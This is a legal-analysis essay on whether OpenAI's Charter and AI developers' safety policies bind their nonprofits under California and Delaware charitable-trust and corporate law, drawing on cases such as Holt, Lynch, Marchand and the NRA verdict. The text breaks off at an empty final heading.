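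### Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons

From 1914 the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons trained osteopaths, doctors who emphasize the musculoskeletal system and treatment by manipulation. In 1961 a majority of its trustees voted to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general declined to act because he thought the change wouldn't harm the public.

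The college's articles stated that it would conduct "an osteopathic medical and surgical college" and teach every present or future branch of learning related to health. The majority relied on the second half of that sentence. The plaintiffs alleged that the college had always taught osteopathy, presented itself to the public as an osteopathic school, and collected donations, scholarship funds and research grants on that basis.

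Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, ruled for the California Supreme Court that the case could proceed. If the allegations were true, the college's purpose was primarily to train osteopaths, and it could teach conventional medicine only as far as that was useful in training them. The trial court had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so Traynor assumed the allegations were true, and the Supreme Court never found that the college's statements had bound it to anything.

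Outside evidence mattered more here than in *Queen of Angels*. The word "osteopathic" was already in the articles, but a court needed to know what it excluded, since both kinds of school taught many of the same subjects. The allegations addressed this by describing osteopathy as a separate profession with its own emphasis in training. They also helped show that the broad words about health were secondary to the narrower ones. Traynor thus used practice and public statements to explain a limiting word, but he didn't have to use them to add one.

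OpenAI's clause has no comparable word. Traynor rejected the attorney general's reasoning because a charity doesn't fulfil its trust merely by using its assets in the public interest. That distinction was easy to draw because training osteopaths is much narrower than serving the public. Benefiting all of humanity is hardly narrower than serving the public, so the distinction would do little to restrain OpenAI's directors unless the Charter, or something like it, gave the clause a more definite meaning.

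### Lynch v. Spilman

*Lynch* supports this view most strongly in principle but settles the least. Medicine Lodge was a club in El Monte, California, that incorporated as a nonprofit in 1943 and bought about thirty acres the next year for $4,000. By 1960 it had only five members, who dissolved it in 1961 and took the remaining land, worth more than $300,000. The attorney general sued, arguing that the club had held the land in trust for charity.

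The club's articles listed twelve purposes. Some were charitable, such as sponsoring activities "for the character building of boys". Others served the members, such as promoting sociability among them and uniting them in "the bonds of friendship". The California Supreme Court concluded from the articles alone that the club had both kinds of purpose. In *Lynch v. Spilman*, Sullivan (1967) also considered how the club conducted its activities, because an organisation's character may depend on that too.

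The attorney general offered nine items of outside evidence. The club's bylaws mentioned only the welfare of boys, and the club stated in its brochures that contributions were tax-deductible. Its cheques and stationery carried the motto "Service to Youth". It had received $500 from a racing club's charity that could give only to charitable organisations, and a former member said he had obtained an official letter on the club's tax status to support the request for the money. The members replied with evidence of how the club had operated in practice. It held monthly potluck meals and an annual Christmas party, paid property tax without claiming a charity's exemption, and had declined to join a local charity appeal.

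Sullivan held that the dispute needed a trial and expressly declined to say who should win. In a footnote, he listed what the trial court should examine, including commitments implied by the way the club ran its affairs, statements its authorised agents made to obtain benefits, and the character it presented to the public. If the attorney general had won on that evidence, the club's statements and conduct would have narrowed its articles in substance by making the members' social purposes secondary. The court left that possibility open and noted that none of the cases the parties had cited decided whether a corporation with mixed purposes could create a charitable trust by its conduct.

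Two parts of the court's reasoning would matter in a case about OpenAI. First, the court doubted whether the people who obtained the tax letter and the $500 had authority to commit the club to a purely charitable status. OpenAI could raise the same doubt about the Charter, because there is no known board vote on it, although OpenAI's later agreements with investors and employees would help show an implied commitment. Second, the court counted the potluck meals in the members' favour. OpenAI's commercial conduct would likewise be evidence, so supporters of the second view can't limit a court to its cautious statements. Not for Private Gain lists reports that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and broke a promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power. The coalition treats these as departures from the purpose, but OpenAI's lawyers could call them evidence that the purpose never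 required those safety measures.

### The Charter in the Not for Private Gain letters

In its April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not for Private Gain used the Charter fairly cautiously. It argued first from the plain text of the purpose clause, then cited the Charter as OpenAI's own contemporary account of how to carry out the mission. The coalition reads the purpose as making AGI go well for humanity, with building AGI only a means to it. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it is OpenAI's own example of the means conflicting with the purpose.

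The coalition also applied this reasoning to OpenAI's suggestion that America needed to reach AGI before China. According to Not for Private Gain, the best response to that concern might be for OpenAI to offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer, or to the US government, instead of competing.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted outsiders to rely on the Charter. Sam Altman said in 2018 that they had made it public "so the public would hold us accountable". When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was asked in 2019 why the company hadn't made its new for-profit arm a public benefit corporation, he replied that it had needed to write its own rules, and the first one he listed was "Fiduciary duty to the charter". These statements resemble the commitments and public representations on Sullivan's list, and they concern the Charter itself,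 not just the mission.

The letter also cites *Holt* and *Queen of Angels*, but for the narrower point that a charity can't abandon its purpose just because the new use of its assets is also worthwhile. To make the Charter part of the purpose, someone would have to combine the two lines of argument. OpenAI holds its assets in trust for its declared purpose. The wording of that purpose can reasonably be read in several ways, so a California court may consider outside evidence. OpenAI explained in the Charter what it meant two years before it put the same phrase in its certificate, so the court should prefer the meaning that fits the Charter.

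This argument can rule out some readings of the clause. If the directors claimed that humanity benefits whenever OpenAI wins the race to AGI, a court could cite the Charter against them, because OpenAI described a race in it that OpenAI ought to leave. But the Charter might settle what the purpose means without every promise in it becoming a term of the purpose. In *Queen of Angels*, *Holt* and *Lynch*, no court took a specific promise from a brochure or a tax filing and added it to the articles. A court that followed these cases closely might accept that OpenAI's purpose ranks safety above winning, and still treat the better-than-even chance within two years as an illustration rather than a term.

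Not for Private Gain went further in May 2025, when it told the attorneys general that they could enforce OpenAI's adherence to "the mission and Charter". It based this on the Charter's priority in the for-profit company's operating agreement and on the nonprofit's complete control of that company, not on the purpose clause. The coalition also asked that the certificate of the company's planned successor include a duty to the mission and Charter. Because the successor would be a separate company and not a charity, this request didn't concede that the Charter lay outside the nonprofit's purpose.

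Another difficulty is that the organisations in all three California cases were incorporated in California, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where courts are more reluctant to consider outside evidence. California's attorney general could reply that the nonprofit operates and holds assets in California, and that section 17510.8 contains no exception for charities incorporated in other states.

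### Whole lines of activity and operating rules

*Queen of Angels* was about whether to run a hospital, and *Holt* was about which branch of medicine to teach. Neither court considered how many nurses a ward needed or which treatments a clinic should offer. Most of a responsible scaling policy is at that level of detail, and reading those details into a charitable purpose would go well beyond what either court did.

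The best reply is that an activity is harder to separate from the way an organisation carries it out than this suggests. In *Holt*, the plaintiffs themselves alleged that the college's training matched that of conventional schools in scope and subject matter. Their case depended on the emphasis the college gave to different subjects. So a change of emphasis could be a breach of trust if it went far enough. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could change any single test without leaving its purpose, but it might breach the trust by giving up safety work altogether, much as the Los Angeles hospital would have done by closing.

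The promise to stop and assist concerns whether OpenAI should keep trying to build AGI at all, so it isn't a detailed rule. The hospital comparison is a problem for the second view here. OpenAI has continuously built advanced AI, described that work to the public and raised money for it, but it has no similar record of standing aside for a rival. If a long-standing main activity binds a charity, OpenAI's directors might have a duty to keep building, and the stop-and-assist promise would look like a plan to close the hospital.

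Supporters of the second view can answer this from the Charter, where OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others achieve the outcome. The hospital corporation never said that helping another hospital would be enough. That answer is persuasive, but it gives OpenAI's words more weight than its conduct, and the California cases don't establish that courts should do so when the two conflict.

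### Gifts that came before the Charter

Under *Pacific Home*, a trust attaches to property when the charity receives it. OpenAI published the Charter more than two years after its founding, so the Charter can't have influenced its first donors. Elon Musk's charitable-trust claim concerned gifts from that early period. Whether the Charter helps define the trust could therefore depend on when OpenAI received the property.

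| When OpenAI received the property | Purpose clause in force | Main public statement of the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to early April 2018 | Fund AI research whose results benefit the public | The founding announcement |
| April 2018 to April 2020 | The same | The Charter |
| After the amendment of 23 April 2020 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The Charter |

Under the second view, the earliest gifts might even be tied to the wrong promises. The mission statement in OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 tax returns, as Fortune quotes it, included helping the world to build "safe AI technology" and a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the returns year by year, found that OpenAI dropped the words about sharing from the 2018 return. If public statements fill out a purpose, an early donor could demand openness, which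 OpenAI later saw as a possible danger. The donor would have a weaker claim to the stop-and-assist promise, since OpenAI hadn't made it at the time of the gift.

One reply is that courts use later conduct to interpret earlier documents. Kaus considered the hospital's activities up to 1971 when he interpreted articles from 1927 and 1941. OpenAI also described the Charter as the result of two years of refinement, so perhaps it recorded what the founders had intended from the start. But this is OpenAI's own description, and two years of refinement may have changed the strategy.

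The case for using the Charter is much stronger for OpenAI's current clause, because the Charter came first. A court interpreting the clause would naturally look at the document its wording came from. It might have little choice when defining "artificial general intelligence", because the Charter defines the term and the quoted words of the clause don't. The clause would be hard to apply without a definition, and OpenAI's own is the obvious one to use. Even a strict reader might accept that definition, but the rest of the Charter doesn't necessarily apply too, because OpenAI didn't copy the rest.

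A court would also have to work out which of OpenAI's present assets came from which gifts. Not for Private Gain puts total donations at $130.5 million, a tiny part of what the organisation is now worth. *Brown* suggests that property is held on the same trusts as the money that paid for it. The Gold Star foundation bought a second property, at Ojai, with members' donations and apparently also with income from the housing project, and Ashburn thought it probably belonged partly to each trust. OpenAI's stake in its business could be mixed in a similar way, with some tied to the 2015 purpose and some to the 2020 one, but nobody seems to have tried to calculate how much belongs to each.

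### Policies that OpenAI can revise

A developer that announces it will review and update a policy gives readers fair warning that its terms might change. OpenAI did this with its Preparedness Framework, so a donor who relied on a particular threshold in it would have had that warning.

The Charter differs in form because OpenAI worded its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it as a commitment. OpenAI's behaviour since then makes the promise look less fixed. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit this promise and imply that the company will put competitiveness first if necessary. The 2018 Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

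Under California's trust rules, a charity can't release property from a trust by changing its mind. In a 1953 case about the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, Traynor upheld an order that put another organisation in charge of the society's property after it had repudiated its charitable trust. If the stop-and-assist promise ever became a term of OpenAI's trust, new principles on a website wouldn't remove it. But whether it became a term is the point in dispute, and a court deciding that question could fairly take the new principles as a sign that OpenAI had always thought of the promise as strategy.

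A better reply is to ask what stays the same from one version of a policy to the next. The Los Angeles hospital reorganised its clinic several times between 1932 and 1958, but it always ran a hospital, and that defined its purpose rather than the clinic arrangements. Similarly, if every version of a developer's policy requires it to test models for catastrophic risks before release, the practice of testing is much better evidence of the purpose than any one threshold. A court could hold the directors to some serious form of testing and still let them change every threshold.

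## The view that a policy is evidence of directors' duties and not a term of the purpose

On the third view, a safety policy never becomes a term of the purpose, and the board can change it by an ordinary vote. But if directors adopt a policy and then ignore it, the policy can help prove that they breached their duties of care, loyalty or obedience. A court might therefore be able to hold directors to serious safety testing without deciding whether testing is part of the purpose.

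A safety policy helps to prove different things under different duties. Under the duty of care, a policy that requires a safeguard suggests the directors knew about a danger and thought the safeguard was needed. Under the duty of loyalty, waiving the safeguard shortly before a share sale that made the directors rich would suggest they acted for personal gain. California courts tend to read the duty of obedience more broadly than Delaware courts do. Under that duty, directors who once wrote that skipping the safeguard would endanger the mission can't easily claim they thought skipping it was harmless.

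The attorney general still has to prove that the directors breached their duty, and the directors can respond with other evidence, such as evidence that the safeguard had become obsolete. That response would be much weaker if the safeguard were a term of the purpose, since directors can't waive a term merely because they have a good reason. The distinction has some practical importance now that California has alleged that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

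### How courts treat a breach of an organisation's own rules

Much of the law on this question comes from accident cases. In December 2001, Estelle Gilson was at the Metropolitan Opera in New York when a man with Parkinson's disease returned to his seat after the lights had gone down. She stepped into the aisle to let him pass, and he fell onto her, knocking her down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera's written guidelines, staff should have escorted him with a flashlight, but nobody did.

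In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (Ciparick, 2005), New York's highest court ruled that the opera wasn't liable. It held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and isn't even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. One judge dissented and would have sent the case to a jury, partly because the guidelines showed that the opera recognised the importance of flashlights. In 2016 the court applied the same principle to a youth hockey association that hadn't enforced its zero-tolerance policy on abusive spectators (New York Appellate Digest).

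A plaintiff may still be able to use evidence of what the organisation knew. In a New York decision published on FindLaw, someone had fallen from a top bunk with no guardrail. The court wouldn't treat the breach of a stricter internal policy as evidence of negligence, but it found a factual dispute because the maintenance director had testified that he and his staff knew unguarded bunks were dangerous. AI safety policies often explain why a safeguard is necessary, so a court that disregarded the requirement could perhaps still consider the explanation.

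Other states give internal rules more weight. In a North Carolina case published on ibiblio, an employer violated its own alcohol policy by letting staff drink on its premises, and a car accident followed. The court held that the policy, combined with the employer's existing duty to control its employees, set a standard of conduct, and that violating it was evidence of a breach.

All of these cases were claims by injured people against organisations. Directors owe their duties to the organisation itself, so these cases are only a rough guide to what happens when a board ignores its own policy.

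### The National Rifle Association verdict

The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, is a much closer example because New York law treats it as a charitable nonprofit. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA and several of its leaders over misuse of charitable funds. She alleged that Wayne LaPierre, who ran the association, had used its money for personal travel, including an African safari.

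The case reached a jury in February 2024. In the *Closing Jury Instructions* (2024) of the New York Supreme Court, which is the state's trial court, Judge Joel Cohen told jurors that they could consider whether the defendants had followed the NRA's bylaws, rules, policies and procedures, but that these were "not conclusive". Neither breaking a policy nor following one settled whether a defendant had violated the statute. This is very close to the third view, and Cohen applied it to bylaws as well as policies.

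Cohen's general instruction on policies didn't tell jurors to disregard rules that were stricter than reasonable care. New York judges may have to give that instruction in accident cases. In another decision on FindLaw, an appeals court faulted a trial judge for letting jurors see a police department's rules on car chases without it. Cohen didn't give a reason for leaving it out, but cases against directors may differ because directors owe their duties to the organisation whose rules they are breaking.

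No one can tell how much the policies affected the outcome. Every question on the New York Supreme Court's *Verdict Sheet* (2024) was about a statutory duty, not about whether the NRA had broken its own policies. The jury found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets and that LaPierre's breaches had cost it $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about $1 million. In *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026), five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously upheld an order that he repay more than $4.3 million and a ten-year ban on his serving as an officer or director. LaPierre hadn't disputed the jury's findings, so the judges had no reason to discuss the policies.

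The jury did make findings about one policy. New York requires the NRA's board to adopt a policy protecting whistleblowers and to oversee compliance with it. ABC 17 News' *NRA found liable in corruption case* reports that jurors found the NRA had lacked an appropriate policy and had mishandled complaints from, or retaliated against, eight whistleblowers. This doesn't show that voluntary policies are binding, because a statute required this one. But the same statute protects people who report in good faith that the organisation has violated "any adopted policy". A New York nonprofit covered by it may therefore be free to ignore its own voluntary safety policy but still be barred from punishing an employee who reports the violation.

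In July 2024, at a second trial on remedies, the state's expert on nonprofit law, Jeffrey Tenenbaum, called the NRA's policy manual "a dumpster fire", according to Fortune's *NRA's expense policies are a dumpster fire, nonprofit law expert says* (2024). He also said that nothing guaranteed the NRA would stick to its reforms without an independent monitor. The final judgment reformed the association's governance and required it to hire a compliance consultant, according to the headline of ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. Cohen thus used the court's own authority, rather than the policies, to make the NRA improve its compliance.

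The case is less helpful on safety because it was about money. Cohen told jurors weighing the charge of mismanaging assets to consider violations of policies designed to protect those assets, and said a transaction that didn't harm the assets wasn't enough. A policy on model safeguards mainly protects the public, and ignoring it might well be profitable. An attorney general would have to show that the release exposed the charity to losses, such as damages from lawsuits, or rely on the duty in *Oberly* to advance the charity's goals.

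The verdict on John Frazer, the NRA's general counsel, shows another limit. Jurors found he had violated his duties, but ABA Journal reported that they also found he had caused no financial harm and there was no cause to remove him. Directors who ignored a safety policy could be in the same position if the model they released happened not to hurt anyone.

### The duty to oversee central risks

In Delaware, the most relevant duty is the duty of oversight, usually called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to their attention, and then to monitor it. They breach the duty if they set up no system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. The plaintiff has to prove bad faith, not just bad judgment, which is why Delaware judges have called oversight claims possibly the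 hardest in corporate law to win.

The leading case on safety arose from an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries in early 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors, alleging that managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 and passed none of them on to the board. The board's minutes for that year mentioned sanitation once, when an executive reported that an outside audit had gone well.

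In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) reversed, for the Delaware Supreme Court, the dismissal of a stockholder's claim against Blue Bell's directors. The Court of Chancery had dismissed it because it thought the stockholder was really complaining that the company's controls hadn't worked. Food safety was "intrinsically critical" to a company that made only ice cream, but the board allegedly had no committee on it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals, audits and government inspections. Strine replied that these showed what managers were doing, but not that the board had any system of its own. He took the stockholder's allegations as true because he was ruling on whether the case could go ahead.

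A written safety policy could strengthen a claim of this kind. Directors who have adopted a policy about a risk will find it hard to deny that the risk is central. If the policy lists the test results that must reach the board, anyone who obtains the minutes can check whether they arrived. A result above a threshold in the policy is an obvious warning, and a board that saw it and did nothing would have trouble claiming that it hadn't understood. This helps the plaintiff prove what the directors knew, which is usually the hardest part of the claim.

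The policy may also help the directors. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose because the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. A claim against General Motors' directors over defects that had killed customers failed because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board, even if the plaintiffs wanted a better one. OpenAI's nonprofit board has the SSC, so a claim that it had no system at all would probably fail. An attorney general would have to prove that directors knowingly let the committee's work lapse or knowingly ignored what it told them.

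*Marchand* doesn't require a safety committee, and directors have wide discretion over how to design their oversight system. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI Safety Committee. That would deal with a board like Blue Bell's, but a company could have the committee and still ignore its safety policy.

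### How far the duty reaches nonprofits

Blue Bell was an ordinary business, but it can be argued that the duty of oversight also applies to Delaware charities. The duty is part of the corporate duty of loyalty, and in *Oberly* the court applied corporate law to a charity's directors. It would also be strange if directors owed less attention to a charity than to a business. Which risks are central would presumably depend on the charity's purpose. For a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, the danger of its own models is an obvious candidate.

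Cohen told the NRA jurors that the board had "an independent obligation" under New York's nonprofit statutes to keep itself informed and to oversee officers and employees. The jury could hold the NRA liable if the board failed to oversee people who were serving their own interests. This mattered because the NRA's lawyer presented the association as the victim of people who had acted in secret. A board that didn't know about misconduct may have a good defence, unless it didn't know because it never tried to find out.

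New York's standard is also easier for an attorney general to meet. Directors there must act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, while a *Caremark* claim in Delaware requires bad faith. A Delaware charity could therefore win a case that a New York charity would lose on the same facts.

The other complication is who can sue. In *Marchand*, a stockholder obtained the company's records and used them to write the complaint. At a charity, the attorney general would normally have to do this. OpenAI's PBC has stockholders, and its directors owe the duty of oversight directly. But a stockholder suing on the company's behalf would seek to recover the company's losses, which are not the same as harm to humanity.

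### One release, three boards

Suppose a Delaware nonprofit has the same purpose as OpenAI's. Its safety policy forbids releasing a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon until outsiders have tested a filter that blocks requests for such help. Tests show that a new model could give that help. The filter isn't ready, a rival is about to launch, and the nonprofit releases the model without the filter.

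The first board meets before the release and hears from the safety staff. It amends the policy to allow sales without the filter if the customers are vetted and monitored, and records why it thinks this is about as safe. The second board leaves the policy unchanged but grants this model a sixty-day written exception with the same restrictions on customers. The third board never reviews the matter. Its managers have the test results, but the board has never arranged for anyone to report such results to it.

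| Board | Only the filed clause binds | Policies fill out the purpose | A policy is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended the policy first | No breach unless the release clearly threatens the purpose | A breach only if the filter itself had become a term | Little evidence of fault if the reasons are sound |
| Granted a documented exception | The same | The same | Some evidence of fault, which the recorded reasons may answer |
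| Never looked | The same, though the directors may have breached another duty | Uncertain, since one lapse may not amount to giving up safety work | Strong evidence of a failure of oversight |

Under the strict view, the answer is the same in every row because the purpose clause and the model's capabilities are the same. The view concerns only the purpose and does not affect directors' duties of care and loyalty. Someone who holds it can also accept the third view, since neither treats the policy as a term of the purpose.

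Under the second view, the result depends on what had become a term. If it was some serious protection against misuse, the first two boards probably complied. If it was the filter, neither the amendment nor the exception would help them. The view may be surprisingly weak against the third board, because a board that fails to check one release hasn't necessarily given up on safety as the hospital in *Queen of Angels* would have given up its main activity.

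On the third view, the quality of the records matters a great deal. The first board's minutes are its best defence if they show that the directors took the danger seriously, but they will be the attorney general's best evidence if they show that the safety staff thought vetting wouldn't work and that the directors cared only about the rival's launch. The second board has a slightly harder task because, by keeping the rule, it has accepted that the filter is normally necessary, so it has to explain why this model is different. It can easily defend one exception with a time limit, but a tenth would suggest that it had abandoned the policy without admitting it.

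The third board looks like Blue Bell's. It has a policy, and Blue Bell's managers had a sanitation manual, but neither board arranged to hear about the danger. The attorney general would have a harder case if the policy had required reports to the board and the directors hadn't read them, because she would have to prove that they consciously neglected the reports. If the managers had hidden the results from a board with a working reporting system, the claim would probably fail.

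A board might also try to approve the release afterwards. For deals between a nonprofit and its insiders, New York accepts later approval as a defence only if the board gave it before the attorney general asked about the deal, found in good faith that the deal had been fair when the nonprofit agreed to it, recorded the violation and the reasons for approving the deal, and set up procedures to prevent a repeat. The rule doesn't apply to releasing a model, but a court would have good reason to be just as suspicious of reasons that directors wrote after an investigation had started.

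### The objection that this view punishes written policies

Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models without a filter, and only one of them had a policy requiring a filter. If an attorney general can use the policy as evidence, the more conscientious developer seems worse off. Lawyers would then advise their clients to promise less, and the public would lose the benefit of those promises.

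*Gilson* offers a partial reply, because its rule lets an organisation hold itself to more than reasonable care without giving injured people extra evidence against it. But it is a New York rule about negligence, and Cohen's instruction on the NRA's policies contained no such limit. The rule would also make the most ambitious safety policies the least useful as evidence. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as reasonable care for a powerful AI model, which is far from settled. If all the leading developers promised a similar filter, including one would start to look like reasonable care, and the rule would no longer protect a developer that left it out.

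A better reply is that writing nothing is also risky. A board with no safety policy, no committee and no reports is in roughly the position of Blue Bell's directors, while a board that has a policy and follows it can use the policy in its defence. Directors can also amend a policy they no longer believe in. On this view, they get into trouble when they keep a policy in force and ignore it, which may also mislead employees and the public.

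This reply works well against the incentive to have no policy but less well against the incentive to have a vague one. *Marchand* requires a good-faith attempt at oversight, and a board can make one without committing itself to numerical thresholds or particular safeguards. A vague policy may satisfy the duty while making any breach harder to prove. Courts could reduce the incentive to be vague by treating a specific policy as stronger evidence of good faith, but they probably couldn't remove it. Laws such as SB 53 make it harder to write nothing, but a developer can still choose cautious wording.

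Repealing a policy just before a risky release would not necessarily protect the directors either. Cohen let the NRA jurors consider events from before the period covered by the claims if they were relevant to whether the defendants later acted carefully and in good faith. By the same reasoning, a court could consider a repealed policy, because the directors would still have known about the danger it described.

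## When a governing document takes in a safety policy by reference

A board that wants its safety policy to be binding can avoid much of this argument by naming the policy in the certificate of incorporation. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, which makes the terms of the named document part of the document that names it. For example, if a lease requires the tenant to follow "the house rules dated 1 January", the landlord can enforce those rules as if they were written in the lease.

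Whether a safety policy becomes binding depends a lot on the wording of the certificate. A certificate can mention a policy without adopting it, or adopt it in a way that lets the board change it soon afterward.

### The general test

Courts generally require three things before they treat an outside document as part of the one that refers to it. The reference must identify the outside document unmistakably, that document must already exist, and the wording must show an intention to adopt the outside document's terms, not merely to mention it.

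A reference to an AI developer's safety policy can be ambiguous because these companies publish so many policies. OpenAI has at least two that someone could call its safety policy. According to Not for Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework largely covers models it deploys externally. If a certificate referred only to "the company's safety policy", a court might have to choose between them after an accident with an internal model.

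Whether a certificate shows an intention to adopt a safety policy depends on the verb it uses. A certificate that requires the corporation to "comply with" a policy adopts it, but one that describes the founders as "inspired by" a policy doesn't. "Guided by" is harder to interpret. A court might take it to mean that directors must consider the policy before they depart from it, which is a much weaker duty than a duty to comply.

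The law of wills shows why the document must already exist. Under the traditional rule, a will can take in a list of gifts only if the list existed when the person signed the will. Otherwise people could change their wills without witnesses by editing the list. Similarly, if a certificate's purpose clause could take in future versions of a policy, directors could change the purpose without the vote and filing that section 242 requires.

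OpenAI's nonprofit could have met this test in its April 2020 amendment, since the Charter already existed. But the part of the clause quoted in *Not for Private Gain* doesn't name the Charter or require anyone to follow it.

### What section 102(d) allows

The general test comes mainly from cases about contracts and wills, but Delaware also has a statute for certificates of incorporation. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code allows a provision of a certificate to be "dependent upon facts ascertainable outside such instrument", as long as the certificate "clearly and explicitly" states how those facts affect the provision. A company might use this to tie the dividend on a class of shares to a published interest rate.

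A certificate's purpose clause can depend on outside facts because it comes under section 102(a)(3), which isn't among the section's exceptions. The provisions that can't depend on outside facts are the corporation's name, its registered office and agent, the details of its incorporators and first directors, any limit on how long it will exist, any limit on its directors' liability, some standard text about deals with creditors, and, for companies with shares, the number and type of shares.

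The rule also covers nonprofits. Section 114 applies the corporation law to nonstock corporations, except for the provisions it lists, and has a further list of exceptions for nonprofits. Section 102(d) is on neither list. Its text also supports this reading, because its exception about shares is limited to corporations "other than a nonstock corporation". Those words would be unnecessary if the subsection didn't apply to nonstock corporations at all.

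It is less clear whether a safety policy counts as a "fact". The statute defines the word broadly, to include "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". A board's vote to adopt a policy is plainly an action by the corporation. But a clause that requires directors to follow the policy depends on the policy's contents, which are distinct from the vote.

### The N-able decision

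The Delaware Court of Chancery considered this distinction in July 2024, in a case about the software company N-able. Before its stock market listing, N-able had signed an agreement with its two largest investors, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo (Stark, 2024). N-able's certificate made some of its rules on electing and removing directors "subject to" that agreement. One provision purported to let the investors remove directors even when they held less than a majority of the votes, according to Troutman's *Delaware Corporate Charters Cannot Incorporate Provisions of Third-Party Agreements by Reference* (2024).

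*What are "Facts Ascertainable" Outside of a Corporate Charter?* (2024) recounts that the defendants relied on section 102(d). Vice Chancellor Laster rejected their argument, holding that the substantive terms of a stockholders' agreement are not "facts ascertainable" outside the certificate. In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, he pointed out that stockholders must approve an amendment to the certificate. If the certificate incorporates a private agreement that the parties can amend on their own, the other stockholders lose that vote. He called the result a "corporate minotaur", part contract and part public document.

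Delaware almost immediately added section 122(18), effective from 1 August 2024, which authorises stockholders' agreements like N-able's, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds Charters Cannot Incorporate Private Agreements by Reference* notes. But a safety policy isn't an agreement with stockholders, and the legislature did not change section 102(d), so Laster's reading of "facts" is still a problem for a charity that wants to incorporate a policy into its purpose clause by reference.

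The seriousness of this problem is debatable. A judge could reasonably confine the N-able decision to private agreements, because a safety policy is usually the corporation's own document rather than a bargain with favoured investors. Nobody outside the board would lose a vote either, unless the charity's certificate lets members vote on amendments. On the other hand, the distinction between a fact and a set of rules doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. A judge who relied on that distinction might refuse to let a certificate incorporate any safety policy by reference, even one with a fixed date.

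A cautious drafter can avoid the risk in two ways. One is to attach the policy to the certificate and file them together, so that the policy is part of the public document and the certificate doesn't depend on anything outside it. The other is to write the duty itself into the certificate and leave only the trigger outside. For example, the certificate could forbid the corporation to release any model that its safety committee has found to pose an unacceptable risk. The committee's finding is a "determination" by a "body", which is what the statute describes.

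The second approach would suit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. The certificate could state the duty in full and provide that it begins when a named panel finds that the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Directors would know what the duty required and what would trigger it, and they couldn't avoid it by editing a web page. They might still be able to influence the panel, so the certificate would also need to fix the panel's membership.

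### Three purpose clauses

Suppose that three Delaware charities develop AI, and that each has a safety policy. Their purpose clauses differ as follows:

- **Bare clause:** "The purpose of the corporation is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity."
- **Dated clause:** the same words, followed by "and the corporation shall develop and release AI only in accordance with its Safety Policy dated 1 March 2026."
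- **Floating clause:** the same words, followed by "and the corporation shall develop and release AI only in accordance with its Safety Policy, as amended from time to time."

The table applies the four questions to each policy, assuming that a court would accept the references as valid. That assumption is uncertain after N-able.

| Question | Bare clause | Dated clause | Floating clause |
|---|---|---|---|
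| Who can change the policy's binding terms? | The policy has none of its own, and the board can change it by ordinary vote | A majority of all the directors, who must also file an amendment | Whoever has power to amend the policy, with no filing |
| Who can enforce it? | Probably nobody enforces the policy itself; the attorney general enforces the purpose | The attorney general | The attorney general, but only the version in force at the time |
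| What remedy follows a breach? | None for the breach alone, though it may be evidence of another wrong | A court can block the release or remove directors | The same, unless the board amended the policy first |
| Does it outlast the board? | No | Yes, until a later board amends the certificate | The duty to follow the policy does, but its contents may not |

The dated clause fixes the policy because the date is part of the filed text. If the directors adopt a new policy in 2027, the certificate still refers to the one from March 2026 until they amend it under section 242(b)(3) of the Delaware Code. The floating clause refers to whatever policy is currently in force, so the directors can change what the purpose requires by ordinary resolution.

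The floating clause still requires the board to follow the policy until the board changes it. In the earlier example, the nonprofit's policy forbids releasing a dangerous model until outsiders have tested a filter. If the board amends the policy before the release, it has complied with the clause. If it leaves the rule in place and grants a written exception, it probably hasn't complied, unless the policy allows exceptions, because it has waived the rule without changing it. If the release goes ahead without the test and the board never considered the matter, the board is in breach.

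Oddly, this could leave a board with good reasons for a single exception worse off than a board that repeals the rule for no reason. (A sensible policy would include a procedure for exceptions.) But this also helps the attorney general considerably. If the release breaches the certificate, she can ask a court to stop it without proving that the directors acted in bad faith, which she would have to prove for a failure of oversight. The directors' good faith would still matter if she sought damages from them.

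Under the dated clause, a board that amends the policy before departing from it is still in breach, because the amendment changes a document that no longer controls the duty. To change the duty, the board must amend the certificate. That may be the point of the clause, but it could also force directors to follow a safeguard that everyone agrees is obsolete until they have filed the certificate amendment.

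### A policy that goes out of date

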